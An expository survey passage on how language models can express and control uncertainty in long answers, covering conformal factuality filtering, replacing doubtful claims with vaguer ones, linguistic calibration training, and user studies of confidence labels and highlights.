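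All of these methods have so far worked on small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models make fewer errors, but that may make the remaining ones harder to train on. If 98% of a model's claims are true, stating 98% confidence in every claim gives a Brier score of about 0.02. Even identifying every false claim could improve the reward by only about 0.02 per claim.

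## Can doubtful claims be removed until the rest is probably all true?

Calibrated confidence in each claim doesn't determine the chance that a whole answer is true. Mohri and Hashimoto (*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, 2024) avoid this problem by using answers that people have already checked. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes the least certain claims from an answer until the rest has a chosen chance, such as 80%, of containing no errors. It works with any model and any confidence scores, without training the model. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's guesses into a set of options with a chosen probability of including the right one.

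### A threshold from nine biographies

Suppose researchers have nine biographies written by the same model. They split each one into claims, give every claim a confidence, and check every claim by hand. For each biography, they write down the highest confidence that any false claim received. Deleting every claim at or below that figure would leave only true claims. Here are the nine biographies in order:

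| Biography | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence in a false claim | 0% | 35% | 42% | 50% | 55% | 61% | 68% | 74% | 93% |

Biography A has no false claims, so its figure is zero. For a target of 80%, the threshold is the eighth smallest figure, 74%. With n checked answers, the position of the threshold is (n + 1) times the target, rounded up. Here n is 9, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The system then goes through each new biography and deletes every claim with a confidence of 74% or less.

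In the two-sentence biography of the botanist, filtering keeps the three claims with 90% confidence and removes the two false claims about her marriage. It also removes the true claim that she trained at Kew, because that claim had only 60% confidence.

The new biography also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which one it is. If the new biography comes from the same source as the other nine, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the ten biographies' scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The system deletes every false claim if the score is in one of the lowest eight places, which are below the threshold, and otherwise leaves at least one. The chance that it deletes them all is therefore eight in ten, or 80%.

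If α is the error rate that the user will accept, the guarantee is

P(every claim left in the new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α

If no two figures are tied, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so a large checked set brings it very close to the target. The method assumes only that the checked answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Answers to questions drawn at random from one pool meet this condition.

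The argument doesn't require errors to be independent. If the model confuses the botanist with another woman and gets ten claims wrong at once, the method still uses only the false claim with the highest confidence. Such clusters are also as likely in the checked biographies as in new ones, so the threshold already allows for them. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated either. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but the system would have to delete far more text.

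The guarantee covers all the remaining claims together, so it doesn't give the probability that each one is true. It is also an average over new questions and over the sets of checked answers that the researchers might have drawn, so the botanist's biography doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being free of false claims. Higher targets require more checked answers. A 95% target requires at least 19, and with fewer, the system can keep the guarantee only by deleting every claim.

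### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sets. They scored each claim by how many of five further samples contained it. They labeled the claims themselves because they found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers.

| Task | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
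| Search-engine questions | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

The share of fully correct answers averaged close to the target over repeated random splits of each set into checked and new answers. But it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so someone with only one checked set could miss the target by a considerable margin.

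An average of 80% can also hide differences between kinds of question. If half of the questions concern famous people and half concern obscure ones, the answers could be flawless for 95% of the first group and 65% of the second. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested about 8,500 biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that, with a single threshold, reliability varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their version lets the threshold vary so that the guarantee holds within each group that the researchers define beforehand, such as a topic or popularity level. It keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. For these biographies they allowed up to three false claims per answer, because guaranteeing none would have required deleting too much.

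They also learned how to combine four confidence scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, so most claims were still removed.

They also propose deciding first how much text to keep, then reporting the chance that all of it is true. For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, but a 63% target kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the system aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and reported probabilities between 50% and 85%, which matched the observed rates well. The reader gets one figure with a clear meaning for the whole answer, but a 63% chance that everything in it is true is not very reassuring in medicine.

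In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) adapt the threshold to each prompt without defining groups. A small network learns from one batch of checked answers to predict how strict the threshold should be for each prompt. The system rescales its scores by that prediction, then sets one threshold on a second batch. Because the second batch is separate, the guarantee still holds on average even if the predictions are poor.

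The tests covered eight subjects, with a target of 80% of answers being fully correct. With a single threshold, 86% of Mistral 7B's answers about inventions were fully correct, but only 73% of those about landmarks were. With adaptive thresholds, the figures were 81% and 79%, and the average gap from the target across the eight subjects fell from 3.60 percentage points to 0.87. But both methods removed between 80% and 92% of the claims in every subject, including about 82% of the correct ones, which left fewer than four claims in an average answer. Adapting the threshold makes reliability more even across subjects, but it can't make up for confidence scores that rank claims poorly.

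### Steps that depend on one another

Deletion can also leave a claim without its support. In one maths solution, the ordinary method deleted the second of two expressions for the slope of a line but kept the next step, which set the two expressions equal. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, had GPT-4o map which steps depend on which. Their method keeps a step only if everything it depends on is also kept, and it sets the threshold using this stricter definition of a correct answer. On competition problems, 90% of its answers met that definition, and it kept close to 80% of the claims.

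The shortened solutions were also more useful to a model. GPT's error rate was 28% without help. When it had to fill in the gaps in solutions filtered at a 95% target, its error rate fell to 10%, compared with 26% for solutions from the ordinary method.

The approach doesn't carry over to biographies. When the researchers tried to map dependencies between their claims, the results made little sense and were sometimes circular. But a biography can have the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a filter might delete the botanist's marriage but keep a sentence about her husband's work.

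### Guarantees that empty answers satisfy

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as fully correct. If a system has an 80% success rate but half of its answers are empty, only 60% of its non-empty answers are free of errors.

In practice, removing doubtful claims can leave most answers empty. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to systems that retrieve documents in several rounds, using each round's results to decide what to look up next. They tested two models on three sets of 60 questions. Without deletion, between 56% and 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, this rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, counting empty answers as fully supported, but only 4% to 31% of claims survived, and only 10% to 51% of answers had any text left. For GPT-4o-mini on search-engine questions,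 fewer than one answer in ten had any text left, and only about 72% of those were fully supported.

Part of this loss comes from the small checked sets. With 30 checked answers and a 95% target, the formula gives 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The threshold is therefore the highest confidence score of any false claim in the 30 answers, so one confident error can set it for every new question. Rounding up also raises the effective target from 95% to 30/31, or 96.8%. More checked answers would help, but not if many false claims score as high as the true ones. The scores in this study measure how closely a claim resembles a relevant document, and a sentence with the wrong year can resemble the document almost as closely as one with the right year.

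In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend also reporting how many answers still contain text after filtering, how many of those are fully correct, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. On biographies, filtering at high targets removed most of the true claims with every type of confidence score they tried. Larger models were not reliably better at scoring claims. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as much larger chatbots, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

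### New questions and wrong labels

The guarantee can fail when the answers used to set the threshold differ from the answers it is applied to. Chen and colleagues set thresholds for Qwen3 4B using claims that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target in some tests, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was large on mathematics.

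They also replaced some true claims in new answers with false ones that the model rated as something it could plausibly have written. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of such claims grew. Adding enough of these claims to the checked answers too brought the success rate back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A company that updates its model, or whose users start asking about new subjects, would therefore need to check a fresh set of answers, and it might not know when this has become necessary.

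Mistakes in the labels matter more here than in an average over claims, because one claim can determine the figure for a whole biography. If an automatic checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another, a biography with 30 true claims has a 45% chance of having at least one rejected. If the model was rightly very confident in that claim, the biography's figure is much too high. Enough such mistakes raise the threshold, so the system deletes more than it needs to. Accepting confident falsehoods is more dangerous, because it makes the threshold too low and the guarantee untrue.

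Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the claims in their answers as true or false. Its labels mostly matched people's on a sample of 40 claims, and where they differed, GPT-4o had usually marked a true claim as false. This may explain some of the heavy deletion in their results. But the checker that Min and colleagues built on ChatGPT mostly made the opposite mistake, marking false claims as true, so automatic labels are not always too strict.

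### Doubt that disappears

Deleting a doubtful claim also hides the doubt from the reader. Someone who reads the shortened biography of the botanist can't tell that the original answer mentioned a marriage, and might conclude that she never married. In a worse example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes, listed four men with that name, and explained that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, with no sign that there are others. Every remaining claim may be true, but a reader who wanted the football player would be misled.

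CURE, the method by Liu and Wang, also drops claims, but its fixed confidence cutoff of 0.8 carries no such guarantee. LoGU, by Yang and colleagues, instead still mentions the subject of a doubtful claim and says what is uncertain. A system could combine the two ideas by listing the deleted claims separately and marking them as doubtful. The guarantee would still hold for the main text, and readers could decide whether to check the rest.

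### Making a claim vaguer

A writer can also keep a doubtful claim but make it less precise. If the botanist actually married in 1867, "She married in 1869" is false but "She married in the 1860s" is true. The vaguer wording is also some sign that the year is uncertain, though readers may take it for a matter of style.

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have a model rate its confidence in each claim and write a series of vaguer versions of the doubtful ones. The system chooses the most specific version whose confidence score exceeds a threshold, or deletes the claim if no version does. The model then rewrites the selected versions as ordinary text.

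To compare this with deletion, they needed a measure of how much information a claim contains. They use the number of people, or other things of the same type, that fit the description:

information = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata listed about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, so replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting it keeps none.

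Goren and colleagues then averaged the share of false claims over different amounts of retained information. On biographies by GPT-5.2, making doubtful claims vaguer gave an average 35.61% lower than deleting them did. Across five models, the mean reduction was 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects.

Fewer errors don't always make an answer more useful. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited answers with the originals, without being told which was which. It rated the edited answer better in 58 cases and the original better in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models that wrote the answers, it rated the edited version better in 3 cases and the original better in 12. In many of those 12, the two versions were about equally correct, so the editing had mainly removed useful detail. With only 20 answers per model, this is weak evidence,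 but it suggests that vagueness helps less when a model's details are usually right.

For a newer model, GPT-5.4, replacing claims with vaguer ones was also only slightly better than deleting them. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, let a system keep each claim, replace it with one vaguer version, or delete it. They tested this on 11,705 claims from the model's answers to 2,280 prompts. Their score gives 1 point for a supported claim in full detail, 0.6 for a supported vaguer one, 0 for a deleted one and −1 for an unsupported one.

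| Method | Claims shown | Supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Show or withhold the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Keep or delete each claim | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, make vaguer or delete | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Working with separate claims is clearly better than withholding whole answers. But the published figures imply that only about 260 of the roughly 880 claims that deletion would have removed ended up in a vaguer form. The difference between the last two rows also depends on the choice to give a vaguer claim 0.6 points. Huang, Xu and colleagues warn that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy, so they recommend reporting how much detail survives as well as how many claims have support.

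Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, prefer vaguer claims to hedges because hedges are hard to interpret. "An 80% chance" may describe the model's confidence or how often it is right, and readers differ over what "likely" means. Their method samples many answers to a question, starts with the most common one and adds others in order of similarity. A model then writes a claim broad enough to cover the resulting group. If the sampled dates are mostly 2020, with some 2019 and 2016, the method adds 2019 first, even if 2016 is more common, because a claim about 2019 or 2020 is easier to express. Checked examples determine how broad the group has to be. This helped a 7-billion-parameter model become more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions, but partly because a vague answer can count as correct.

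All three methods set their thresholds by the error rate among individual claims or short answers. This gives a weaker guarantee than requiring everything in an answer to be true. Huang, Xu and colleagues also calculate their safety margin as if claims were independent, although errors in the same answer often occur together.

Mohri and Hashimoto's proof can be used to avoid both limits, because it applies to any series of edited answers that ends with an empty one. For each checked biography, researchers could find the threshold above which every selected version is true. They could then pick the eighth smallest of the nine thresholds, as before. The guarantee would again cover the whole biography, and "She married in the 1860s" could stay in it.

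## What does a reader learn from many statements of confidence?

A biography may not answer a reader's question even if every claim left in it is true. Suppose it says that the botanist married in the 1860s, and a reader wants to know whether she was already married when she went on an expedition in 1866. She could have married before or after the expedition. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model calibrated if people who read its long answers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

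### Forecasts in place of one figure

Their example is a doctor who reads a model's note about a patient. Suppose the note gives condition A a 60% chance, B 30% and C 10%. It may also cover the patient's history and medicines, with different degrees of doubt about each. To choose a treatment, the doctor asks what the patient has and forms a forecast from the relevant part of the note. A question about when the symptoms began calls for a separate forecast. The doctor doesn't need one confidence figure for the whole note, and nobody has to decide what counts as one claim, because the questions determine which parts of the text matter.

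In symbols, z is the text, x is a question about its subject, and f is the reader, who turns the two into f(x, z), a list of probabilities for the possible answers. The model is calibrated for that reader if, for every forecast p and every answer y,

P(the right answer is y | f(x, z) = p) = p(y)

Among patients for whom the doctor forecasts 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, about 60% must have A, 30% B and 10% C. A weaker version applies only to the answer the reader thinks most likely. When the doctor gives the leading diagnosis 60%, it must be right 60% of the time. If a text makes one claim with one stated confidence, the definition is the same as the ordinary one for single claims.

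Calibrated forecasts matter because people act on them. Suppose 60% of patients like this one have A, 30% have B and 10% have C. A drug that cures every patient with A and nobody else will cure 60% of them, while a drug that cures 80% of patients with either A or B will cure 72%. The doctor can see from the honest note that the second drug is better, but the first would look better if the note wrongly gave A 95%, B 3% and C 2%. Choosing correctly depends on the probability of B, so the weaker version of calibration wouldn't be enough to protect the doctor. Band and colleagues train for the full version, but the calibration errors they report measure only the weaker one.

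### From eight drafts to one paragraph

Training starts with quiz questions from TriviaQA. A model turns each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject, such as the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel on a ship. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, writes eight drafts for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2 then merges each set of drafts into one summary, in which the stated confidence in a claim reflects how often it appears in the drafts. For example, if seven of eight drafts about a botanist say he was born in Bristol and three mention a surgeon, the summary might call Bristol very likely and give the claim about the surgeon a 40% chance of being true. Finally, Llama learns to write such summaries without the drafts.

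This stage turns sampling consistency into sentences a reader can use, and it needs only one run after training. It has the same weakness as sampling consistency, since a mistake that appears in all eight drafts gets high confidence.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original quiz question. The reader is made up of two trained models, one that lists the answers the paragraph offers and one that gives each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer. As with any proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest reward on average by expressing its actual uncertainty. In the medical example, the honest note would score −0.90 on average and the overconfident one −1.47.

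Because the simulated reader rates each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to 1. A paragraph could then get a high reward by making two rival answers both look 90% likely. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract five times the distance between the sum and 1 from the reward. Two answers at 90% add up to 1.8, so the reward falls by 4.

### Results for a small model

The table compares the finished model with two others that started from Llama 2 7B. One was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and the other learned from the summaries but not from forecasts. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE. For the question sets, accuracy is how often the reader's leading answer was right. SciQ contains science exam questions, and BioASQ contains expert-written biomedical questions.

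| Test | Trained for right answers | Summaries only | Summaries and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Biographies, by claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

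The model trained for right answers almost never expresses doubt, so the simulated reader treats it as 100% confident. Its ECE on the question sets is therefore its error rate, which makes it a weak baseline for calibration. The summaries-only model is a more informative comparison. Compared with that model, learning from forecasts cut ECE by about a third on TriviaQA and SciQ and by nearly half on Jeopardy, and accuracy rose slightly. On BioASQ, the subject furthest from the training questions, the gain was small and confidence still differed from accuracy by 34 points on average.

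A weak model can also be about as well calibrated as a strong one. With eight example summaries in its prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.119 on TriviaQA, close to the small model's 0.108, although GPT-4's accuracy was 80%. Simply asking GPT-4 to include probabilities lowered its ECE there only from 0.220 to 0.212.

None of the models had trained on biographies. Band and colleagues checked the claims in 500 biographies with a version of FActScore and had Claude 2 turn each expression of doubt into a number. The model trained on forecasts was better calibrated than the others, but its ECE of 0.266 is too high for a reader to take its percentages literally.

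The results with human readers are weaker evidence than they look. The readers could see the right answer while they judged paragraphs for 1,008 questions. They reported how much confidence a paragraph gave its leading answer and whether that answer was correct, so they were interpreting the text more than forecasting. Of the 117 people who took a first test, 15 reached the main study, and Band and colleagues then removed five whose ratings had stopped agreeing well with Claude's. The remaining ten were therefore selected partly for reading as Claude does, yet their confidence ratings for the final model correlated with Claude's at only 0.63.

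Later work mostly still aims to put confidence into the text, but without the simulated reader. LoVeC, by Zhang and colleagues, compares a confidence score after each sentence with evidence, and Jiang and colleagues broaden the claim itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) first corrects a model's confidence, then rewrites its answer with hedging phrases chosen from a list to match the corrected figure.

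### Which reader, and which questions?

The same paragraph can be calibrated for one reader and not for another. Suppose a model writes "likely" beside claims that are true 75% of the time. Someone who takes the word to mean 75% will make calibrated forecasts, but someone who takes it to mean 90% will be overconfident. The trained model mostly avoids this problem by writing percentages, though a reader who distrusts chatbots may discount even those. Band and colleagues leave the interpretation of vaguer phrases to future work.

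They also told both human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew. This lets them test the text by itself, but a real doctor would combine the note with other evidence. If a blood test points to B, the doctor should lower the probability of A, unless that probability already reflects the test, in which case the doctor would be counting the same evidence twice. Even if a note is calibrated for readers with no other information, readers who have more may still make poor forecasts.

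The training has a different gap, because one question determines the reward for a whole paragraph. If the question is where the botanist was born, the reward doesn't depend on whether the paragraph is right about her marriage. Asking many questions about each paragraph would make the reward depend on more of its claims, but here each request came from a single quiz question, so the reward always concerned the central fact. The model trained for right answers, whose reward also depended on one question, made the kind of error this can miss. Its paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel correctly names *Treasure Island*, but it says Long John Silver arrives at the inn, when in the novel it is Billy Bones.

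Calibrated forecasts about separate questions also don't show how likely the answers are to be wrong together. In principle the definition can cover this, because one question could be whether the botanist's birthplace and teacher are both as stated. Quiz questions seldom take this form, so the training did little to calibrate the model on such combinations.

Learning from summaries raised accuracy on biographies to 44.5%, from 39.9% for the model trained for right answers. This surprised Band and colleagues, who attribute it to less precise claims that still count as correct. In one example, the final model's biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, states with certainty that he had a profound impact on Formula One cars, which is true but tells the reader little. The same biography expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is from South Africa,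 so a reader would split a forecast between two wrong answers. A reward based on forecasts should discourage vagueness about details that the questions cover, but not about other details.

### What "likely" means to different people

Researchers need some way to turn words into numbers before they can score them. Band and colleagues gave Claude a table from a 1990 study by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten:

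| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% |
| Likely, probable | 75% |
| Good chance | 65% |
| Toss-up | 50% |
| Possible | 30% |
| Unlikely | 15% |
| Doubtful, improbable | 10% |
| Almost impossible | 5% |

For *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people gave numbers for 14 such expressions. The researchers attached the expressions to statements that nobody could verify, so that people's own beliefs would interfere less. As a group, people gave higher numbers to more confident phrases. But people can agree on the order and still have different numbers in mind. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of large individual differences over phrases like "very confident".

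Like any error in confidence, these differences matter more as claims accumulate. If a biography marks ten independent claims as "likely", a reader who takes the word to mean 90% will put the chance that all ten are true at about 35%, while a reader who takes it to mean 75% will put it at about 6%.

Percentages need no translation but can still be ambiguous. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about chatbot answers with a confidence figure underneath. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought it showed how closely the answer matched its source, and another took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A figure next to a single claim at least couldn't be read as the share of the answer that was accurate.

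### Longer explanations and first-person doubt

Readers also judge confidence by features other than stated probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini were correct. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' confidence, taken from token probabilities, reached 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities therefore contained information about errors that was missing from the explanations.

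The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. In a third version, the model only stated its answer and how sure it was. People trusted the short explanations more than the bare statements, and the long ones most. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (average AUROC 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57).

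The longer texts in these experiments still supported only one answer, whereas a longer biography usually makes more claims. If length raises trust there too, readers will trust longer biographies more even though they are more likely to contain an error. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer answers to open-ended questions.

First-person hedges strongly affected people's estimates. For all three models, estimates were lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". To simulate a model that hedges appropriately, the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's token-based confidence. People's estimates then became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

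Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped people know when to doubt an answer, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. When people in the multiple-choice experiments chose an answer themselves, they kept the model's 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Few of them knew enough about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. A hedge in a biography is more useful if the reader can look up the doubtful claim.

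The exact wording of a hedge may also matter. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people trusted and relied on answers, and small differences in phrasing changed the effect. A model that varies its hedges for style could therefore shift readers' beliefs even when its confidence is the same.

### One label for a whole answer

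Warren and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people in the United States. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers had no indicator, and others had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or sources together with hedged or confident wording. The researchers showed high and low confidence on both correct and incorrect answers, so they could separate the effect of the indicator from that of the answer's correctness.

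Both effects were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were the same to two decimal places. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points for correct answers and fell by 1.42 for incorrect ones. High confidence led to larger overall drops than low confidence did.

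People saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the chatbot's confidence was usually reliable, and the effects might grow with regular use. Any single label is also limited because it has to cover every claim in an answer. In the gardening example, the incorrect answer about a snake plant was wrong about watering and sunlight but right about temperature, and it had one confidence figure for all three. One interviewee suggested highlighting the parts to check.

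### Marks inside the text

People seem to like highlights that show how factual each part of an answer is. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) compared ways of showing this in two experiments with 208 people. Participants preferred color-coding on every phrase, and found accuracy easier to check with it than with plain text. Showing the factuality scores also increased their trust, which is a benefit only if the answers were reliable.

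Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested four ways of treating an answer on 148 people: highlighting the less factual parts, highlighting the more factual parts, removing the less factual parts, and making the less factual parts vaguer. Removal and vagueness led to higher trust than either kind of highlighting, and people thought the answers were just as good. This suggests that a company that wants users to trust its chatbot has a reason to hide doubts, whether or not seeing them would help readers make better decisions.

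Highlights may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *HoT* (2025) raises this concern about its own method, which highlights the facts an answer relies on. As a possible remedy, the researchers had another model rate each highlight. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in correct ones, so a low rating is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But 73% of the highlights in wrong answers still got a high rating. Highlighting uncertain passages instead made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones, according to a study that Warren and colleagues cite.

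*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing many confidence marks in a long answer. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 prepared long texts, written by Qwen3 8B, for a teammate and had to choose five points in each text to check. In one version, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. In the other, a system called U-Lens listed specific doubts in order of priority, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it. Both versions used the same underlying method to score individual words and sentences.

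| | Label on every sentence | Prioritized doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on accurate text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correct verdicts on checked points | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in verdicts could easily be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. Several people found that the sentence labels marked too much and left them to work out where to start. This supports the worry that many confidence statements can overload a reader. But U-Lens also added explanations and marked smaller pieces of text, so the ranking may not be the only reason it did better. The study also didn't test a version without marks, so it can't show whether sentence labels are better or worse than plain text.

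A short list of doubts has its own drawbacks. Six of the 18 participants said it broke up their reading or could make them overlook the rest. One said they would never check an error in a sentence that the system hadn't marked, so the cutoff for marking a claim matters a great deal. In earlier interviews by Mei and colleagues, one person suggested first showing parts with confidence below about 30% or 40%. If the system showed only those, a claim with 60% confidence would look as safe as one with 99%, although four in ten claims at 60% are false.

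There appears to be no experiment in which people read a long answer with many confidence statements and then estimate the chance that each claim is true. Mei and colleagues measured what people checked, and Band and colleagues' readers considered one question per paragraph. So it is unknown whether someone who reads that the botanist was almost certainly born in Bristol, probably trained at Kew and has a 30% chance of having married a surgeon will remember three degrees of doubt or only a general impression of the whole biography.
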